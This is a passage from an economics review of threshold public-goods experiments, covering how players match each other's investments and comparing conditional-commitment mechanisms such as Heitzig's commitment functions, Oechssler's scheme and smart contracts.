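| Average total investment | €121.20 | €101.40 | €83.00 |
| Lowest and highest totals | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Groups that invested at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correlation between first-round and later investment | −0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Players who said they invested less because others invested little | 3% | 25% | 40% |
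| Players who said they invested more because others invested a lot | 5% | 8% | 8% |

The correlations are the best evidence on how players responded to each other. When groups knew the threshold, those that started slowly invested more later, and all of them reached the target. They could not have done this if every player had only matched the others' investments, so at least some members must have been making up the shortfall. When the threshold was uncertain, groups that invested little at first kept investing little. The group with the lowest total, €26, invested €6 in the first round, while the group with the highest total when probabilities were unknown, €118, invested €14 in the first round.

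In Dannenberg and colleagues' regression for the two uncertain treatments, each extra euro a group invested in round one was associated with €5.65 more over the next nine rounds. If groups had repeated their first-round investment in every round, the figure would have been €9. The lower figure is what one would expect from people who match imperfectly. At their first-round pace, groups with known probabilities would have raised €116 on average and those with unknown probabilities €106, but they fell short by €15 and €23 respectively.

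The same correlation could also arise without matching, because generous people may invest a lot both early and late whatever the others do, and some groups may happen to contain several of them. The questionnaire supports matching more directly, though it relies on players' own accounts of their motives. It also suggests that people lower their investments to match others much more readily than they raise them. The proposed targets made little difference to what players did. The targets averaged between €115 and €124 in all three treatments, including the one where groups invested only €83.

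Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about where the threshold lies causes cooperation to collapse, while uncertainty about the damage from crossing it does not. The share of groups that succeeded fell from 80% to 7%. However, a later experiment with a very similar design did not reproduce this collapse.

### Summed investment and the weakest link

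In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), 580 participants in Vienna played in groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token invested paid each group member €0.05. If the group missed the threshold, each member lost €15. In the summed version, the group needed to invest 150 tokens in total. In the weakest-link version, every member had to invest at least 15. Some groups knew the threshold, while others knew only a narrow range (140 to 160 in total, or 14 to 16 each) or a wide one (100 to 200 in total, or 10 to 20 each).

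Participants played one round without communication. They then played a second round in new groups, with no feedback between rounds, and made non-binding pledges before investing. The table gives the average probability of reaching the threshold in the second round, calculated from the groups' investments.

| Threshold | Summed investment | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 60% | 90% |
| Narrow range | 74% | 46% |
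| Wide range | 50% | 15% |

Uncertainty had no significant effect on groups whose investments were added together, but it badly hurt groups in the weakest-link game. The average investment hardly changed in either case, but investments became more spread out. With a known threshold, 99% of the weakest-link players invested 15 tokens or more. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 5% invested nothing. If such players are distributed at random, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one. In the experiment, 40% of the groups had a member who invested too little to meet any possible threshold.

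Matching the mean would further harm such a group. If a player sees eight others invest 15 and one invest nothing, the average is 13.3, and a player who matches it, rounding down, would invest 13. If the required minimum is 15, two members are now below it. In the summed game, the remaining players can make up for a free-rider, but only by investing more than the average.

Communication helped in both versions. When the threshold was known, only 30% of groups reached it without pledges. Participants were more likely to keep their pledges when others had pledged similar amounts, which looks like conditional cooperation based on expected investment. It could also be self-interest, since a token is more likely to help avoid the €15 loss when others are investing enough. Carlsson and colleagues did not vary the pledges, so they can't separate the two explanations.

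Pledges may also explain the conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg. In their 2014 follow-up, participants pledged about as much as those in Vienna but invested only half of what they pledged. They had played five practice rounds, in which they could see whether others kept their word. Conditional cooperators who had seen broken pledges would have reason to invest less. Carlsson and colleagues mention the practice rounds as a possible cause but doubt that such a small design difference should matter so much.

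Information about the threshold can also help players predict each other's investments. *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) uses a two-player game in which each player has 10 units and can invest 0, 5 or 10. The threshold is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and reaching it pays each player 15. Without further information, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Own investment | Partner invests 0 | Partner invests 5 | Partner invests 10 |
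|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

A selfish player matches a partner who invests 0 or 5 but free-rides on one who invests 10. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time, rising to 39% when players could privately acquire a signal that was right 90% of the time, and to 50% when they could also see whether their partner had acquired one. In that last case, players invested more if their partner had the signal and less if not. They were apparently adjusting to what they expected their partner to invest, although they could see only whether the partner had acquired the signal.

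### When early investment counts for more

Wicker tested whether people stop waiting when early investment is more effective. 300 students in Tilburg played in groups of five for nine rounds. Each had 36 units and could invest up to 4 per round. The threshold was 90, and players in a group that missed it each had a 70% chance of losing their savings. In half of the groups, every unit counted equally. In the other half, a unit counted as 1.5 in the first three rounds, 1 in the next three and 0.5 in the last three.

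Players responded strongly to the weights. When early units counted for more, groups invested more in the first three rounds (an average of 38.4 units, against 27.7 without the weights) and less in the last three (16.1 against 25.8). The success rate was 63% with the weights and 53% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average earnings were 14.9 units with the weights and 13.1 without.

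The weights make it hard to succeed with the waiting strategy that evolved in the simulations. A group that invests nothing for four rounds and then the maximum for five raises 100 units when all rounds count equally, but only 70 with the weights. If all five players instead invest 4 units in each of the first three rounds, they then reach the threshold of 90 and keep 24 units each. Matching would sustain these high early investments, but players would have to stop matching once they reached the threshold.

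Wicker also tested whether players were more likely to invest nothing when their group had invested less so far, and found no clear relation. This is a poor test of matching because a high total might encourage matchers to invest but lead gap-fillers to hold back because the target is close, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would relate each player's investment to the others' average in the previous round and, separately, to the amount still missing.

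### When the threshold returns every round

Many resources need continual protection rather than one large investment. Buechel, Dubois and colleagues, in *Sustainability as a dynamic game* (2025), model this with players who receive an endowment each period and decide how much of it to spend on preserving the resource. The next period's endowment stays the same if their total spending reaches a threshold and shrinks permanently if it doesn't.

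In an experiment by Buechel and colleagues, people who managed the resource alone reached the threshold more often than groups of four, and lowering the threshold made groups more cooperative. The lower threshold made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, although investing nothing remained one too. Buechel and colleagues derive these predictions for players who respond only to the current state of the resource, not to who invested what before, so their theory excludes matching by assumption. The treatment comparisons are as consistent with selfish players who respond to incentives as with conditional cooperators.

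In *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025) measured matching more directly. Their 884 participants in Sweden and the Philippines played the usual four-player linear game for 20 rounds. Some groups also faced a possible disaster in every round. There was a 10% or 40% chance that the experimenters would check whether the group had invested at least 60 of its 80 units in that round. In the basic version, if the check found that the group had invested less, its members lost everything they had earned so far.

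Investment was 27% higher with the risk of disaster than without it, and groups passed 58% of the checks. Across the three disaster treatments with a fixed threshold of 60, the average group total rose from 53.0 units in the first round to 62.7 in the last. If all participants had exactly matched the average of the others' investments, the total would have stayed near 53, below the threshold. Some participants must have been responding to the threshold or to the growing savings they stood to lose.

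Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson fitted a line for each participant, relating the participant's investment to the others' average in the previous round. They classed a participant as a conditional cooperator if the line sloped upwards and crossed 10 units, and as an unconditional cooperator if it stayed above 10 throughout.

| Type | Linear game | With possible disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 36% |
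| Unconditional cooperators | 24% | 56% |
| Free-riders | 11% | 4% |
| Unclassified | 5% | 4% |

Participants facing disasters also moved less towards their group's average from one round to the next. Matching therefore seems to be weaker when a group has a threshold to reach. However, the label "unconditional cooperator" includes both people who always invest an equal share of 15 units and people who invest more when the others fall short. It may also include some matchers, because in a group that stays near 15 units each, the others' average varies too little to tell how anyone responds to it.

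The amounts invested within groups were far from equal, though, so many high investors evidently tolerated members who invested little. If they had matched the others' average, they would have invested less.

Groups that had just failed a check did not change their investment significantly in the next round, but they raised it in the two rounds after that and then levelled off around the threshold. Groups that had failed by 10% or less cut their investment sharply at first. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson attribute the delayed increase to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a second check is less likely right after the first. Unlike in the collective-risk game, a shortfall in one round doesn't add to what the group must invest later, so groups can recover more easily.

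Groups in this experiment invested more when the threshold was uncertain. When it could be anything from 50 to 70 units, their total investments moved towards 70. Dannenberg and colleagues' results probably differ because their range was wider. Covering every possible threshold costs 70 of the 80 available units here, but in their game it would have cost players all their money and left them nothing to protect. In Vienna, too, the most common investment with the narrow range was 16 tokens, just enough to reach the highest possible threshold if everyone invested the same.

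Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson then simulated groups of four for 200 rounds, giving each player the average fitted line for their type. The more unconditional cooperators there were, the more groups ended up at or above 60 units. The simulated players responded only to the others' average in the previous round, so they couldn't increase their investment in response to a failed check the way real participants did. The simulation therefore probably understates how often real groups would recover from a shortfall.

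## Making the match binding

In most of the experiments so far, players who wanted to match the others had to guess what the others would invest or react to what they had invested earlier. Economists have designed mechanisms in which players submit a condition, such as "I will invest if at least three of you do", and a program works out who invests. A player can then offer to match without the risk of being the only one who invests.

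### One condition per player

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proposed such a mechanism for groups whose members repeatedly choose whether to invest. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes an experiment with it. Five players each had 10 points per round, and everyone earned 6 points for each player who invested. Each player entered a number from 0 to 5 and would invest only if at least that many others did. Entering 0 meant always investing, and entering 5 meant never investing, since there were only four others.

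If several outcomes satisfy everyone's conditions, the computer picks the one with the most investors. If all five players enter 4, their conditions allow either everyone or nobody to invest, so the computer has everyone invest. If they enter 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the three who entered 2 invest. In general, the computer finds the largest number K for which at least K players entered a number below K, and those players invest.

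In a single round, the mechanism has equilibria with zero, two, three, four or five investors. Reischmann and Oechssler narrow these down by considering how players change their numbers from round to round. They assume players avoid any number that would lower their earnings if the others repeated their last entries. They also assume players choose only "unexploitable" numbers, which can never make them invest for lower earnings than they have now, whatever the others enter next. Once a group is doing well, the second condition is stricter than safety because it protects a player's current earnings, not just the maxmin payoff.

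Suppose three players have entered 2 and two have entered 5. The three investors earn 18 points each and the other two earn 28 each. Either of the other two can switch to 4 without risk, because nothing changes unless both switch. If both do, all five players invest and earn 30 each. So the group can always leave an outcome with three investors. When four invest, however, the fifth player earns 34 and would earn less by joining them.

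Reischmann and Oechssler prove that, under these assumptions, play can settle only on Pareto-efficient outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In this game, those are the outcomes with four or five investors.

Reischmann's 195 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups, some using the mechanism and others playing the ordinary voluntary game. In one version, everyone benefited from the project. In another, each player had a 20% chance of not benefiting, and players knew only whether they themselves benefited. The table shows how often players who benefited invested in the last ten rounds.

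| | With the mechanism | Voluntary game |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Some players may not benefit | 81% | 53% |

Investment rates started at similar levels with and without the mechanism, but then fell in the voluntary game. When everyone benefited, every group using the mechanism had at least four investors in each of the last four rounds. When some players might not benefit, investment under the mechanism dropped sharply at the end. Reischmann attributes part of the drop to players whose attempts to free-ride on a group that needed them caused investment to collapse.

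The theory predicted the final outcomes better than it described individual choices. Only 41% of entries in the first version and 53% in the second met both assumptions. Even so, 14 of the 20 groups using the mechanism settled on an outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. In the voluntary game, 8 of the 19 groups settled on an outcome, and 4 of those outcomes were efficient.

A player who follows the floor-of-average rule in this game always enters 4, so if everyone in a group followed it, one player who didn't benefit could stop all investment. Each player had a 20% chance of not benefiting, so about two thirds of groups would contain at least one such player. Yet in the second half of the experiment, these groups reached investment rates as high as those of groups without one. Since players who didn't benefit entered 5, the others must have been willing to invest with fewer than four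 other investors.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the mechanism to variable amounts. Each player sends two messages of the form "I will invest x units if the total is at least y". When participants knew everyone's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto efficient, and participants invested more than in the voluntary game. When participants did not know everyone's payoffs, investment still showed no decline over time.

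These experiments used linear games, so they don't show how well the mechanisms work when there is a provision threshold.

### Commitment functions and the core

In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Jobst Heitzig lets players submit an entire function instead of one or two conditions. A player's commitment function c_i gives the most they agree to invest for each combination of the others' investments. It must be non-decreasing, so a player can't offer less because others invest more. A set of investments is feasible if

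$$a_i \le c_i(a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The mechanism selects the largest feasible set of investments. There is always a single largest one. If each player invests the higher of their amounts from any two feasible sets, the result is also feasible, because nobody's limit falls when the others invest more.

Ann and Bob play a linear game with λ = 0.75, and each has 20 tokens. Ann submits a step function that commits her to invest 12 tokens if Bob invests at least 12, and nothing otherwise. The table shows what happens when Bob submits various step functions.

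| Bob's commitment | Ann invests | Bob invests | Ann's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 if Ann invests at least 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 if Ann invests at least 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 if Ann invests at least 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 if Ann invests at least 12 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Bob does best with the commitment in the first row, and if he chooses it, Ann does too. Investing 12 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if both switched to "20 if the other invests 20", each would gain 10.

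In a strong equilibrium, no group of players of any size can change its members' commitments together so that all of them gain. Investing 20 each is a strong equilibrium, but investing 12 each is not.

An outcome of the underlying game, without commitments, is in the core if no group could choose investments that all its members would prefer to that outcome while everyone outside the group invests nothing. Heitzig proves that the outcomes of strong equilibria are exactly the core outcomes if players prefer to invest less themselves and never object to others investing more.

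If an outcome is outside the core, some group could do better on its own, and its members can bring this about by changing their commitments. Now suppose the outcome is in the core, and each player commits to investing their share only if all the others invest at least theirs. A group that deviates either keeps investing at least as much without getting more from the others, or causes everyone outside the group to invest nothing. Neither result is better for all of the group's members.

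Of Ann and Bob's 441 possible outcomes, 287 are Nash equilibrium outcomes under the mechanism because they leave neither player with a loss. The core contains only the 27 outcomes in which one player invests 20 and the other at least 7.

Core outcomes can still be very unequal. If Ann invests 20 and Bob 7, she gains 0.25 and he gains 13.25. In the usual four-player game with λ = 0.4, the core includes the outcome in which three players invest all 20 tokens and the fourth invests nothing. The three investors gain 4 each, but they can't do better without the fourth player, who gains 24 and has no reason to join them. If the three had followed the floor-of-average rule instead, the fourth player would have gained nothing.

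### Reaching an efficient outcome by changing offers

Heitzig also proposes a way for players to find a core outcome. Everyone starts by offering nothing, and then players revise their commitments one at a time. On their turn, each player picks their favourite of the outcomes that the others' commitments allow. In the simplest version, the player then offers to invest any amount that would leave them at least as well off as in that outcome. Heitzig proves that if each player does this once, the group reaches a core outcome.

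If Ann goes first, Bob is offering nothing, so her favourite outcome is for both to invest nothing. She then offers to invest up to three times whatever Bob invests, since this never leaves her with a loss. Bob's best response is to invest 7, which gets Ann to invest all 20 of her tokens. Bob gains 13.25 and Ann gains 0.25. If Bob went first, their positions would be reversed.

Ann would have done better to offer less, and Heitzig acknowledges that such modest behaviour isn't very realistic. Heitzig therefore also studies players who choose their offers at random, ranging from this generous one to the step function that asks for exactly their favourite outcome. In this case, the proof shows only that if the outcomes converge, they almost surely converge to the core. That they always converge is still a conjecture. In 100 simulations with three countries, nearly all had come close to the core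 after 30 rounds.

Oechssler starts from the problem that a player who asks for more may destroy a working agreement. Suppose four players in the usual laboratory game each offer to invest 10 if the others invest at least 30 in total. If one player changes their offer to "20 if the others invest 60", no outcome satisfies all four conditions and investment falls to zero.

In Oechssler's mechanism, each player therefore makes two statements. They can keep "10 if the others invest 30" and add "20 if the others invest 60". Nothing changes until all four have added the second statement. The mechanism then picks one of the two outcomes at random. If it picks 20 each, it rewrites both of each player's statements to match that outcome and shows everyone the new versions. Players may then change them, but anyone who asks to invest less now risks bringing the whole group back to zero.

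Convergence to an efficient outcome doesn't require players to know each other's preferences, and some players may not even care what the others invest. But Oechssler's proof assumes that players expect the others to keep their rewritten statements, which the others may not have written themselves. Oechssler calls this assumption crucial. Convergence may also be slow. Oechssler suggests speeding it up by always picking the outcome with the highest total investment, but in a threshold game this could bring back the waste described earlier.

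Oechssler cites some evidence from larger groups. In an experiment by Casari and colleagues, a version of the mechanism worked with 15 players. A fundraiser for Ukraine also used a related rule, under which people promised to donate X euros if at least X people promised at least that much (for example, €50 if at least 50 people promised €50 or more). The fundraiser collected more than €60,000, but Oechssler doesn't estimate what an ordinary appeal would have raised.

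### Running the rule as a smart contract

Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a smart contract in which each player publishes a reaction function that they can't change afterwards, together with a deposit that caps their investment. A coordinating contract collects the functions and deposits, computes a fixed point, makes the investments and returns the unused money.

Suppose four players submit the floor-of-average rule in the usual laboratory game, but three can deposit up to 20 tokens and the fourth only 12. Starting from full deposits, the contract reaches a fixed point in five steps.

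| Step | Each of the three richer players | The fourth player |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |

The contract then invests 12 tokens for each player and returns 8 to each of the richer three. Everyone gains 7.2.

The calculation is easy because the functions are monotone. Other functions may have no fixed point, as when one player wants to do the same as a second player, who wants to do the opposite of the first. They may also have several fixed points, with different players preferring different ones, and the contract would then need a rule for choosing between them.

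The example also shows a weakness of average matching. If all four players invested their full deposits, the richer three would gain 8.8 each and the fourth 16.8, which is more than any of them would gain if each invested 12. The same contract could achieve this if the players submitted different functions. Each of the richer players could commit to investing 20, and the fourth 12, provided that the others also invest their full deposits.

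### What the mechanisms require

The mechanisms differ in how much players need to know and in who makes sure that they keep their commitments.

| Mechanism | What players must know | How it selects an outcome | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reischmann and Oechssler | Their own benefit and the last round's entries | Most investors allowed by everyone's conditions | The program that runs the game |
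| Heitzig | Their own preferences and the others' current commitments | Largest feasible investments | A regulator, or each country's own laws |
| Oechssler | Their own preferences and the rewritten statements | Random choice among compatible outcomes | Each country's own laws, or deposits and contracts |
| Gudmundsson and Hougaard | Everyone's payoffs | A fixed point, the highest one in the example above | The smart contract |

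Gudmundsson and Hougaard's equilibrium analysis assumes that players know everyone's payoffs, but a player who adopts the floor-of-average rule in a linear game is safe without even knowing λ.

### Enforcement

All these mechanisms depend on players being unable to back out. In the experiments, the computer carried out the commitments, so participants could not break them. Promises alone are much weaker, as the broken pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment showed.

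Oechssler argues that countries can manage without a central authority if each writes its conditional commitment into national law. A government that broke its promise would automatically release the others from theirs, and so would have little to gain. This works best when countries act in small steps, because the others can then stop before they have done much. It protects them less once they have closed power stations or spent their money, and a government that can pass such a law can usually repeal it.

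A smart contract avoids this problem for money that players have already deposited. It is less useful for commitments to cut emissions or protect farmland, because someone has to report whether the players did so. Players also have to lock up their money in advance, which may be difficult for poorer players.

Another approach is to penalize players who break the agreement. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, studies agreements under which players forfeit some of their payoff if they don't cooperate. Suppose that in the usual laboratory game, each player can invest either 20 tokens or nothing. Investing nothing leaves a player 12 tokens better off, so a penalty of 13 makes investing the best choice whatever the others do. If everyone signs, the only equilibrium is for everyone to invest, and nobody pays the penalty. The contract can be written to take effect only if all players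 sign, so that nobody risks being the only one bound by it. But then a single refusal cancels the agreement, and someone still has to collect the penalty from any player who breaks it.

### Choosing among many equilibria

Making commitments binding doesn't determine which commitments players choose. If everyone else refuses to invest, a player can't change that with a conditional offer, so universal refusal remains an equilibrium. Heitzig's strong equilibria exclude it, but only by assuming that players can plan a joint change. Heitzig also considers a mechanism that selects the smallest compatible investments instead of the largest. Under this mechanism, every equilibrium for two players with step functions leads to no additional investment.

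Repetition helped Reischmann's participants find efficient outcomes, even though they couldn't talk to each other. Countries that negotiate a treaty only once would not have 20 rounds to practise. They could agree on a common rule, such as matching the average, which would make coordination easier but require them to accept roughly equal investments.

### Players with different interests

Players may not accept equal investments when some gain much more than others. *Social dilemmas among unequals* finds that extreme inequality prevents cooperation in a model of repeated games where players rely on reciprocity. Binding commitments don't remove this problem, because players still have to find the agreement worthwhile.

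Heitzig gives an example of three countries with different benefits and costs from cutting emissions. If each country considers only its own interests, their welfare levels are 5.5, 8.6 and 10. The cuts that maximise their combined welfare would raise the total from 24.1 to 45.6 but leave the first country with 0, because it can cut emissions most cheaply and benefits least. Heitzig notes that this outcome lies outside the core. By Heitzig's theorem, an ordinary Nash equilibrium could not sustain it either, since the first country would do better by committing to no additional cuts. Heitzig nevertheless writes that such an equilibrium could sustain it.

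The other two countries would gain 11.6 and 15.3, enough to compensate the first. The general version of Heitzig's mechanism allows this by letting players commit to several things at once, including payments to each other.

Countries sometimes make such deals already. At the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, they agreed on a package of different measures to help the world economy. Heitzig shows how conditional commitments could have produced the same package. The United States would have offered to cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would have offered to cut tariffs if Germany increased its growth, and so on through the group. Matching the average would have been meaningless here, because tariffs, oil imports and economic growth have no common unit.
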